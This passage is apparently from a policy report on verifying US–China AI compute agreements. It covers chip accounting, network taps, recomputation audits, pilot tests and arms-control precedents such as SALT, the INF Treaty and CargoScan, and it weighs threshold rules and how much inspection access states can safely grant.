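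Scher and Thiergart consider a limit on outside connections especially promising for this reason. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. If the slow connection carries 10 million bits a second, it can send about 300,000 words or parts of words every second. A full set of corrections for a model with a trillion numbers, at 16 bits each, would take more than 18 days to send. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could apply such a limit with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not need to see any code.

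The limit becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If a new method reduced the data exchanged by a factor of 1,000, the 18 days in this example would fall to 27 minutes. A single group of 128 chips could also train a small model or modify a finished one. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover inference and post-training, the training a model receives after its main run.

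Another option is to allow only chips that cannot train models. Several companies now sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI expects that these would probably be inefficient for the main stage of training, if they worked for it at all, but that a determined government might use them anyway. A reliable check would need chips designed to prevent training.

Power meters are less intrusive than inspections of equipment or code. Training and inference can produce different patterns of power use, and a verifier could try to tell them apart from the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a hostile state tried to mislead the verifier. It might become feasible if the operator gave the verifier temporary access to code, so that the verifier could record the power use of real, permitted jobs.

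Compute accounting adds up what a cluster has done from several kinds of evidence. The operator logs every job, and the verifier checks a sample of the entries, then works out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours. At 360,000 unexplained chip-hours a month, this site would take more than six years to accumulate enough for such a run. Twenty similar sites would together take less than four months, so small gaps at each site can add up to a serious one for the whole country.

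### Whether the declared job is what ran

A log is only the operator's own account. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their systems, but that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. To trust a log, the verifier needs evidence that the operator could not have made up.

Attestation takes this evidence from the chip itself. When the system starts, protected circuits calculate a digital fingerprint of the software being loaded and sign it with a key stored in the hardware. The verifier compares the signed fingerprint with that of the declared software. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, already offers attestation as part of its "confidential computing" features, which also protect data while the chip is processing it.

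*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that these features protect customers who process sensitive data on someone else's computers. Treaty verification is a different use. The operator might be a government that can take a chip apart and study it for years, and the verifier might also suspect the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually provide the most precise evidence of any layer, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems that remain.

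Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, argues that rival states should stop trying to build complex chips that both can trust. In Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, he points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His alternative records the traffic of a data centre and lets each side check it with its own computers:

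1. Glass splitters copy all the data that enter or leave a group of servers.
2. A simple device called a network tap turns the copied data into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change but does not reveal what they contain.
3. The verifier receives the hashes. The operator calculates the same hashes to confirm that the tap is not sending out anything else, and keeps the original data together with a list of the jobs they belong to.
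4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a sealed audit room at the site.
5. Computers belonging to each side repeat the job in that room and compare their results.
6. The computers send out only a short verdict in an agreed form.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops the part of this design that records the data. The operator cannot alter the record afterwards and does not know which parts the verifier will audit. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, uses the same sampling arithmetic as for missing chips to calculate that 300 random audits with no failures give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have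 to anticipate future methods of analysis.

If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it has failed the audit. A repeated job that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault. Even honest repetition can produce small differences, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *TOPLOC* compares fingerprints of a model's intermediate calculations and accepts small differences between them. In its developers' tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. These results are encouraging, but the tests covered whether commercial providers run the model they claim to run, and they don't show how the method would perform against a hostile state.

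Recomputation is harder for training than for inference. A question to a finished model has a clear input and output, and a small machine can repeat it. Training can run for a long time without producing a clear output, and under typical conditions an auditor would have to repeat a section of it on the entire data centre. A reply in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until ways to verify training are ready. This is sensible, but most proposed AI agreements would restrict training, which recomputation, the most developed method, does not yet cover.

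Taps also cannot record work that never crosses the boundary. A job that runs inside a group of servers and leaves its results in memory may produce no suspicious traffic. Cankaya therefore adds checks on the contents of memory and assumes that guards and cameras watch the equipment at all times.

Cryptography may eventually make the sealed audit room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without exposing a model's weights (the numbers it consists of) or data. This is true in principle, but producing such a proof has typically taken at least a thousand times as much computation as the original task. In *Frontier Red Team*, the AI developer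 Anthropic reports progress on faster proofs, mainly through a system called FlashProve. Cankaya treats these proofs as a second option for when they are practical.

### What the pilots have tested

Two companies have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is developing a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building a test site inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Neither has published results from a complete system, so there is no public evidence yet of how well such a system would withstand a determined attack.

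Amodo has published tests of individual components. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether a server could hash the traffic on a connection that carries up to 400 billion bits a second. The server has to process each packet of data separately. The faster hashing methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, which Amodo considers realistic, but no method kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. Some links in leading data centres are already twice as fast as the one tested, and links four times as fast are coming into use in 2026. This design would also need roughly one server for every monitored link, which would take up a lot of space.

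Amodo's other test is for work that taps cannot detect. If the operator regularly wipes its machines' memory, hidden results cannot survive from one period to the next. To prove the wipe, the operator must fill the memory with data calculated from a value the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the correct answers arrive in time, the data must have been in the memory, leaving almost no room for anything else.

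Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a wipe would take about 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system without the disks, and about 24 hours with them. Amodo extrapolated both figures from tests on other hardware, and it corrected its first calculation, which had left out part of a security requirement. Losing the machines for a day might be acceptable once a year but not once a week, so the disks are an obstacle to frequent wipes.

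Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to test three kinds of claims about AI chips: where they are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The project is supposed to last 18 months and uses two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. Lucid builds the verification system, and a partner institute hires a team to attack it. Lucid does not see the attack plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

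One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful progress, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error equals the work of 10,000 chips. Random errors would partly cancel out over repeated measurements, but a constant error would remain. The system must also detect when someone moves the chips without permission and when network traffic exceeds an agreed limit.

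Lucid describes expanding the project from two servers to 100,000 chips as an unsolved problem. It says that its tools cannot reveal what happens on undeclared chips, and it does not consider the system good enough for a treaty. It also reports Amodo's view that the wider field has made significant progress on the basic algorithms but is behind schedule on securing the recomputation servers, installing taps and carrying out physical audits. According to Amodo, attack tests of recomputation have not started. Lucid Computing's *AI Infra Field Guide* describes a further test site in Sunnyvale, California, which has only one cabinet and is not a large training cluster.

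### How soon the missing parts could be ready

Harack and colleagues find that states could already verify many AI agreements, mainly ones about cooperation, such as a joint project to which each state contributes resources. States could also verify some transfers of chips or knowledge, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They conclude that agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies cannot be verified today either, and might still not be verifiable after five years.

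These answers deliberately rest on pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train AI efficiently across many sites, that better algorithms will quickly make each chip more valuable, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work in detail. An agreement that left out military computing might be easier to verify. One of the schemes that Harack and colleagues consider workable has two main parts. Operators would install specialised verification hardware in their data centres, and the parties would build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could test each other's records without seeing the secrets in them.

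Baker and colleagues have similar expectations but describe the goal differently. They think each of their six layers could verify compliance by itself if governments built it in full. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on a literature review, their own analysis and interviews with 18 experts. Much of the work remains. For instance, researchers have to find a way to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared job, and engineers have to build server enclosures that reveal tampering. The layers that rely on people could be ready sooner.

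Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start because they think access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can count chips that cannot report their location securely, and the operator can show the verifier some of its code if nobody can classify jobs from power use alone. They concluded in 2024 that states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, although most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research. However, every increase in access exposes more of the operator's secrets.

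*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese, American and other authors, groups the possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, inspections would be oversight-based, zero-knowledge proofs proof-based, and network taps infrastructure-based. According to the paper, the three approaches are complementary, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing. The joint authorship shows that researchers from both countries can agree on which questions to study, though it does not commit either government.

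Redesigned chips would take longer than most other options, because new chips have to enter production and then outnumber the old ones. Cankaya writes that lead times for AI hardware are measured in years. Suppose a secure design took only one year to reach mass production, every new chip then used it, and the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year. The new chips would make up half of the stock after two years, or after three if the design took two years to reach mass production. They might provide half of the computing power earlier, since newer chips are usually faster. But the old chips would still work, so governments would have to retire them, monitor them or attach new devices to them.

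Devices that fit existing chips avoid most of this delay. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version, a secure processor beside each AI chip, in less than two years. The processor could save copies of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Cankaya wants a system that operators could install within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already sell, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%. He calls his design a working draft, and no one has yet shown that a complete system can meet these requirements.

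Within a year, governments could realistically set up chip declarations, inspections of large sites, cameras and whistleblower channels. They might also test taps at a few data centres. These measures would give fairly good evidence of where declared chips are and weaker evidence of what they are used for.

| Claim | Best present check | Maturity in late 2026 | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
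| Declared chips are where their owners registered them | Inspectors and cameras, with signal-delay checks for a rough location | Inspections could start once governments grant access; signal-delay checks are not secure against a state | Chips that nobody registered |
| No large undeclared data centre exists | Satellite images, power data, chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers combined | Most of the methods exist, but their combined reliability is unknown | A few thousand chips in ordinary buildings, or small sites working together |
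| A cluster only runs finished models | Slow outside connections for small groups of chips, plus accounting for chip time | Mostly at the design stage, though slow connections need only minor changes to equipment | Training methods that exchange little data, and small gaps that add up across sites |
| A declared job is the one that ran | Network taps and recomputation of random samples | Component tests published, but no results from a complete system | Training jobs, work that never crosses the taps, and technical faults that look like cheating |

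## Choosing rules that limited tools and limited access can check

Whether an agreement is verifiable depends on its rules as well as on the tools for checking them. A slow network connection can help show that a cluster is not training a large model, but it gives no information about how people use a finished one. Negotiators who lack the tools to check the rule they want can sometimes write a different rule that their tools can check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

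### What satellites could count

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles. Satellites could photograph silos and missile submarines, but they could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators therefore froze the number of launchers, which each side could check without inspectors, even though the damage each side could do depended on its warheads.

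An attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 had failed because the Americans wanted extensive inspections and the Soviets refused them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on military missiles and space rockets becoming easier to tell apart. In 1962, American intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites, so a picture of a rocket on its pad could show a missile or a space rocket. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two explanations are compatible, because better satellites help only if the forbidden object looks different from the permitted one. This is a problem for AI because training and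 inference can take place in identical buildings.

The freeze limited each side's silos but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, carried three warheads, while the missiles it replaced carried one. By 1975, the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs, which added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher.

Satellites were one reason for this gap. Another was that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads in 1972 and had little wish to give up its lead. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the ABM Treaty, the part of SALT I that limited missile defences. When an omission suits one of the parties, better tools will not give that party a reason to close the gap.

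Neither side could see how many warheads the other's missiles carried, and SALT II, in 1979, partly solved this problem with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile, whatever was inside. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, so it could apply the rule without looking inside the missiles.

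Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes a similar substitution in War on the Rocks, where he imagines a US–China agreement to declare training runs above a compute threshold. He chooses training compute rather than what a model can do because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is complete.

### How much access is safe

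American satellites could count Soviet missile silos without Soviet help, but monitors cannot measure the total computation used in an AI training run unless the operator gives them access. Access that reveals whether a state is complying usually reveals other information too. Coe and Vaynman argue that this added disclosure is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while another watches for it. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds within a given period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. Success would leave the cheater better off by *D* than getting caught would, and the agreement produces benefits worth *S*, which end if the cheating comes to light. Apart from a discount for future payoffs, the agreement can deter cheating if

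[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λD* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either by succeeding or by being detected, multiplied by the benefits that would end. The right side is the expected gain from an attempt, minus its cost. If *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *D* is 50 and *k* is 1, the watching state has to detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If *D* doubles to 100, it has to detect at least 89%.

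The formula gives a minimum level of access. Coe and Vaynman show that there is also a maximum. Inspectors may learn so much that their own government would gain more from attacking, or from building weapons against the weaknesses they found, than from keeping the agreement. Suppose this happens once access is good enough to detect more than 75% of attempts. With *D* at 50, any detection rate between 33% and 75% would satisfy both sides. With *D* at 100, the minimum is 89%, so no rate would satisfy both.

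If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, an agreement would always be possible in this model, even on a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly. This partly answers the argument that a decisive lead in AI rules out a deal. Detection would still have to be close to certain, but enough access could make it so, and the remaining obstacle would be the secrets that access exposes. However, the result assumes that a cheater can achieve little between checks. The model also leaves out false alarms, which, as Coe and Vaynman note, would make an agreement harder to sustain.

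They found the trade-off in three very different settings. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Limits on large warships needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work.

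Iraq in the 1990s shows how a refusal of access can be misread. Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes, but the same office also protected him from coups, including some that the United States supported. Senior American officials took his refusal as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened his security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them, and the 2003 war would have been avoided. The claim about the war is speculative, but the case shows that a refusal of access is weak evidence of cheating when the site contains other secrets.

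Large AI clusters contain many such secrets. Daley writes that to confirm a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them and what they are computing. The same facts could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

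A third party could get around the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides must trust the third party to report violations and to keep its other findings secret. The United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Daley's joint secretariat would face the same risk, because its staff would presumably include nationals of both rivals.

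### Telling one use from another

Vaynman and Volpe use two measures to explain why monitors need more access to some technologies than others, and why access is more dangerous for some. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Monitors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. The second, integration, is how widely the technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. A close look at a highly integrated technology exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. They applied both measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

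| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits and at first needed no inspections | Warships: states relied on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and drones: no agreed limits |

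Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". Almost the only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. Inspections might have settled whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

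Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside and both will be part of many other systems. They describe the challenges of controlling AI as insurmountable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, makes the related objection that counting and capping suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent.

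These objections are strong against a rule that forbids military AI and allows civilian AI. Daley's rule would make a government declare any large run, whoever ordered it, so it does not depend on that distinction. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, in the 1920s and 1930s. This would have been easier to check than a limit on military vehicles, but they would have lost the civilian benefits. A duty to declare large runs avoids most of that loss, since civilian developers could continue as long as they declared their runs and accepted monitoring.

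Monitors would still have to distinguish training from inference and large runs from small ones, and the access problem would remain. Daley places large clusters between missile silos, which are conspicuous and do one job, and biotechnology, where the same equipment can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The historical data offer little help in deciding which comparison is closer, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors. They note that most of the excluded technologies would have counted as hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreement has limited them. A compute rule would therefore have no close precedent, which is a reason to start with a modest rule.

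### A sensor at the factory gate

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles that was hard to monitor by satellite because they were small and their launchers could move at night. They also had to deal with the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the permitted SS-25. Soviet negotiators called the SS-25 "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20, according to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists.

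Full access to the plant would have settled the matter but also exposed the design of the SS-25. The negotiators instead allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the plant, patrol its perimeter and watch its exits. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah. When a railcar carrying a sufficiently long missile left Votkinsk, a cable pulled it through a building containing an X-ray system called CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the system measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to tell the two types apart. Coe and Vaynman write that the sensor would identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of a permitted one.

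CargoScan reduced the risk of access but did not eliminate disputes. In February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape, presumably because the Americans could study a recording later. On 1 March, the Soviets refused to let a missile go through the scanner. They removed the missile on the evening of 9 March, and two more railcars left without a scan. The inspectors did look inside the first missile's canister, as the treaty allowed. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both governments then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the measurements. The Federation of American Scientists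 records that the scanner was working by the end of March, about 20 months after the inspectors had arrived.

The compromise worked because the banned and permitted missiles differed in a simple physical dimension and had to leave through a few guarded exits. Both governments had also become willing to accept incomplete access. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviets could hide some violations, and that the Soviet leadership had decided its generals were covering up their own incompetence more than protecting any vital secret.

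For Daley's rule, the equivalent of the second stage is the total computation in a run, which is also a single number and would not reveal the developer's methods. But no scanner can measure it from a passing object, so monitors would have to work it out from chip records, power use and network traffic, which contain far more information than the total. A sensor could serve roughly the same purpose as CargoScan if it kept those records inside the data centre and released only the total.

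### Declaring large runs, banning them or judging behaviour

The same threshold can support very different rules. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 116 days to complete a training run of that size. If the developer had to declare the run 60 days before starting it, the other government would have almost six months to prepare for the finished model.

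If the developer did not declare the run, the warning would depend on how often the secretariat received evidence. With monthly reports and another month to obtain access, inspectors might arrive 60 days after the start, with about eight weeks of the run left. But 400,000 chips could finish the same run in 29 days, possibly between two reports. Daley therefore wants continuous evidence, or evidence produced during training, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

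A ban on runs above the threshold would use many of the same tools as a duty to declare them, but the tools would need to work better, as Wiesner's reasoning about disarmament implies. Under a duty to declare, both sides keep developing AI, so a government that hides a run gains some surprise and perhaps a few months. Under a ban, the other side has stopped, so a hidden run could produce a large lead. If the gain from hiding a run is 1 under the duty to declare and 20 under the ban, and the loss from getting caught is 4 in both cases, the chance of detection needed to deter hiding rises from 20% to 83%.

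A ban also has the advantage that any large run would be a violation, so one credible witness could expose it. Under a duty to declare, monitors must also check whether a run they discover matches a declaration, and a government could declare one project while training something else. But a ban would make every big cluster suspect, including military ones, and operators would have to show that their clusters were not being used to train large models.

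Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone. For example, governments could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Nobody would have to enter a data centre to check this, because the victim would notice the attack. The victim would still have to prove who was responsible, which might mean revealing its intelligence sources. The greatest drawback, as they acknowledge, is that a response can come only after the damage.

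A rule could also require every powerful model to behave in a certain way before release, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. This would give earlier warning, but inspectors would need to test the model itself and confirm that the developer later released the same version. They could also miss dangerous behaviour that their tests did not provoke.

| Rule | What monitors must establish | What else they may learn | When the warning comes |
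|---|---|---|---|
| Declare runs above the threshold | Declared runs match their descriptions, and no other large runs exist | The timing and size of major projects, chip stocks and bottlenecks | Before a declared run, or during a hidden one if evidence arrives quickly |
| Ban runs above the threshold | No run of that size is taking place anywhere | What every large cluster is used for, including military ones | During a hidden run, if evidence arrives quickly |
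| Forbid attacks using AI | Who carried out an attack, and that AI was involved | Little about data centres, though the accuser may expose its sources | After the harm |
| Require safe behaviour in tests | The tested model behaves safely and is the one released | The model's abilities, and possibly its design | Before release |

The Alva Myrdal Centre also thinks arms control experience favours modest rules for AI. It finds that reporting duties and agreed triggers for further action transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems or training data. The duty to declare fits that description best, although its warnings are only as reliable as the checks for hidden runs. It could be combined with a rule against attacks, since the two need different evidence.

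### When better methods outrun the threshold

A compute threshold can stay fixed while developers get more capable models from the same amount of computation. The limit on launchers in SALT I had the same kind of weakness, since the number of launchers stayed fixed while the number of warheads on each one grew.

Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations would achieve what once took 10²⁷, and nobody would have to declare it. The parties could lower the threshold by the same factor of eight, but the tools would then have to find smaller sites. A run at the original threshold used 100,000 chips for 116 days and, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, drew 150 megawatts. With the same chips and duration, a run at the new threshold would need only 12,500 chips and about 19 megawatts. Faster chips would reduce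 the number needed further. A threshold that follows capability may therefore fall too low for satellites and power records to be useful.

Heavier use of inference creates a different gap because, as Daley acknowledges, it can add new capabilities without a new training run. Reasoning models can work on a problem for longer before they answer, and an operator can run many copies at once and keep the best result. A developer could train a model with half the threshold amount of computation and then use 100 times the usual computation on each hard problem. Lowering the training threshold would not reveal the extra inference. A threshold for inference might, but a popular commercial service also uses enormous amounts of it, so a high total would not be suspicious in itself.

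The usual reply to the first problem is to build in a safety margin. If the parties worry about what a run of 10²⁷ operations can produce today, they can require declarations from 10²⁶. When the computation needed for a given capability halves every *d* months, a margin of *m* lasts for

*d* × log₂ *m* months.

A tenfold margin would last about 40 months if each halving took a year, and 20 months if each took six months. But more developers would have to report from the start, and monitors would have to look for runs that need a tenth as many chips.

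A margin gives the parties time to revise the threshold, and the treaty can set the revision dates in advance. Deciding how far to lower the threshold is harder. The companies that developed the algorithms have the best evidence about them, and a government that proposed a large reduction might reveal how efficient its own laboratories had become. An automatic schedule would avoid that disclosure but could lower the threshold too quickly or too slowly. The parties could combine the two methods by lowering the threshold by a set amount each year unless both agree on a different figure.

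A threshold that triggers a duty to declare is easier to lower than one that triggers a ban, because lowering it adds paperwork and monitoring rather than stopping work that was legal the day before. An agreement could also follow the example of SALT II's counting rule and treat every cluster above a certain size with fast connections between its chips as a training cluster, unless the operator shows otherwise. Inspectors can check a cluster's connections more easily than its operator's intentions, although training methods that need little communication would weaken this rule too.

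None of these steps makes compute a permanent measure of danger, and Daley does not claim that they could. He calls the rule a warning indicator and expects that what monitors measure will have to change with the technology. On that view, the agreement can still work if the rule erodes somewhat, as long as the parties notice and still want to respond.

### Whether suspicion feeds on itself

Daley argues that the problems of access and proof make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides. The other side then knows less about compliance, and opponents of the agreement there use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle, because software that detects hidden training runs can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A government must also consider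 what future AI systems could extract from data it hands over today.

The dispute over Iraq followed this pattern closely. The United States kept asking for more access, Iraq resisted to protect the regime, and the resistance deepened American suspicion. The talks on anti-satellite weapons fit the pattern less well. The superpowers could not agree on what proof would be sufficient and feared the necessary inspections, but their demands did not clearly escalate.

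The INF Treaty is evidence that the loop is not inevitable. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections either. The United States then asked for less access and found a sensor it could use to answer a narrower question. In the dispute over CargoScan, Soviet fears did lead to restricted access and an American protest, but a technical compromise settled it within a month.

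Whether the loop keeps escalating depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each new demand for access is half as large as the last, demands of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20, and the parties may be able to meet them. If each is 20% larger than the last, the demands grow without limit. Nobody has measured these reactions for AI, so Daley's argument identifies a risk but cannot show that the loop will prevent an agreement.

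Explanations of what drives the loop also differ. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition is a serious obstacle only because safe access is usually too limited to satisfy sceptics. If they are right, better sensors should reduce the opposition. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, treats politics as a more independent cause, since opponents can always describe another way to cheat. The scanner dispute partly supports both views. The original treaty had a purpose-built sensor, which gave the two governments something specific to repair, as Coe and Vaynman's view suggests. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the Bush administration still worried that conservatives would use the dispute against new arms treaties, which fits Daley's view.

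### Reporting only the result

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would specify in advance what each device can reveal, then test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

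Reports that give only a simple answer can protect a lot of information. Suppose 50 clusters each send a weekly message containing only "compliant" or "not compliant". If every cluster reports "compliant", the secretariat receives 2,600 messages a year and learns almost nothing about the research. However, a missing message may reveal a breakdown, and a spy who reached the records behind the messages would find them valuable. Less frequent reports would conceal more about the timing of a laboratory's work, but a 29-day run could then finish before anyone noticed it.

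Filtering also cannot hide what the rule is meant to disclose. A duty to declare large runs means the other government must learn that one is about to start. The system can conceal the code and data, and perhaps the exact location, but a government whose most important secret is that the run exists will not accept the rule in any form.

Daley admits that filterability against a hostile state "remains conjecture". He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole monitoring system would be safe. The system also could not control what intelligence agencies infer from satellites, hiring or publications. CargoScan shows that a great power will sometimes accept a sensor limited to one narrow check, but it took measurements at the exit of one factory. An AI system would have to protect continuous streams of data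 at many sites. Cankaya's network taps and sealed audit rooms follow the same principle, but nobody has published a test of how the complete design withstands attack.

The admission weakens the case for monitoring every AI cluster in the near future, but it matters less for an agreement that leaves the most secret sites closed. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iran nuclear deal, which gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that an agreement with perfect transparency might have been impossible because Iran would have considered it unsafe.

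An AI agreement could similarly limit how many chips each side keeps in its military data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at the entrance, much as they watched the railcars at Votkinsk, without seeing what the chips computed. With an allowance of 20,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a secret run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 19 months. A run of 10²⁶ would take only 58 days, so the allowance would have to shrink as better algorithms reduced the number of operations needed. It also would not cover smuggled chips. Despite these weaknesses, the rule could give the parties some warning before anyone had proved that filtering works against a state.

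## Whether a limited start leads to stronger verification

The third premise is that a limited system can raise confidence and make stronger rules possible. If so, an agreement that only counts chips, or leaves the most secret sites closed to inspectors, might be worth having because it could lead to stronger rules. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, though partly in response to their own failures. The ban on biological weapons started equally weak and never gained inspectors.

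### Confidence and reassurance

Early confidence is a justified increase in each side's estimate that the other is complying. The increase is justified only if the evidence would probably have looked different had the other side been cheating. Friendly summits and clean reports from inspectors who had no chance of finding a violation can reassure governments, but they don't justify greater confidence.

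Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is complying. Its monitoring system has a 50% chance of detecting a violation in any year, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if there is none. After a year without an alarm, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 74%.

If each year gives an independent chance of detection, a second year without an alarm raises the estimate to 84% and a third to 91%. But if alarms were equally likely under cheating and compliance, the estimate would stay at 60% however many years passed without one.

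Most limited systems can detect only some kinds of cheating, which caps the confidence they can justify. For example, a government might start with an 80% estimate that its rival is complying, a 5% estimate that it is misusing declared sites and a 15% estimate that it has a secret site. Inspectors who visit only declared sites can eventually rule out misuse there, but they learn nothing about whether a secret site exists. Even after hundreds of clean visits, the estimate of compliance cannot rise above 80/95, or about 84%.

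A first declaration is useful because later evidence can contradict it. According to Baker, when North Korea accepted IAEA nuclear inspections, the first visits showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. This rightly reduced confidence in North Korea. A register of AI chips could provide a similar baseline, even if inspectors cannot yet tell what the chips compute.

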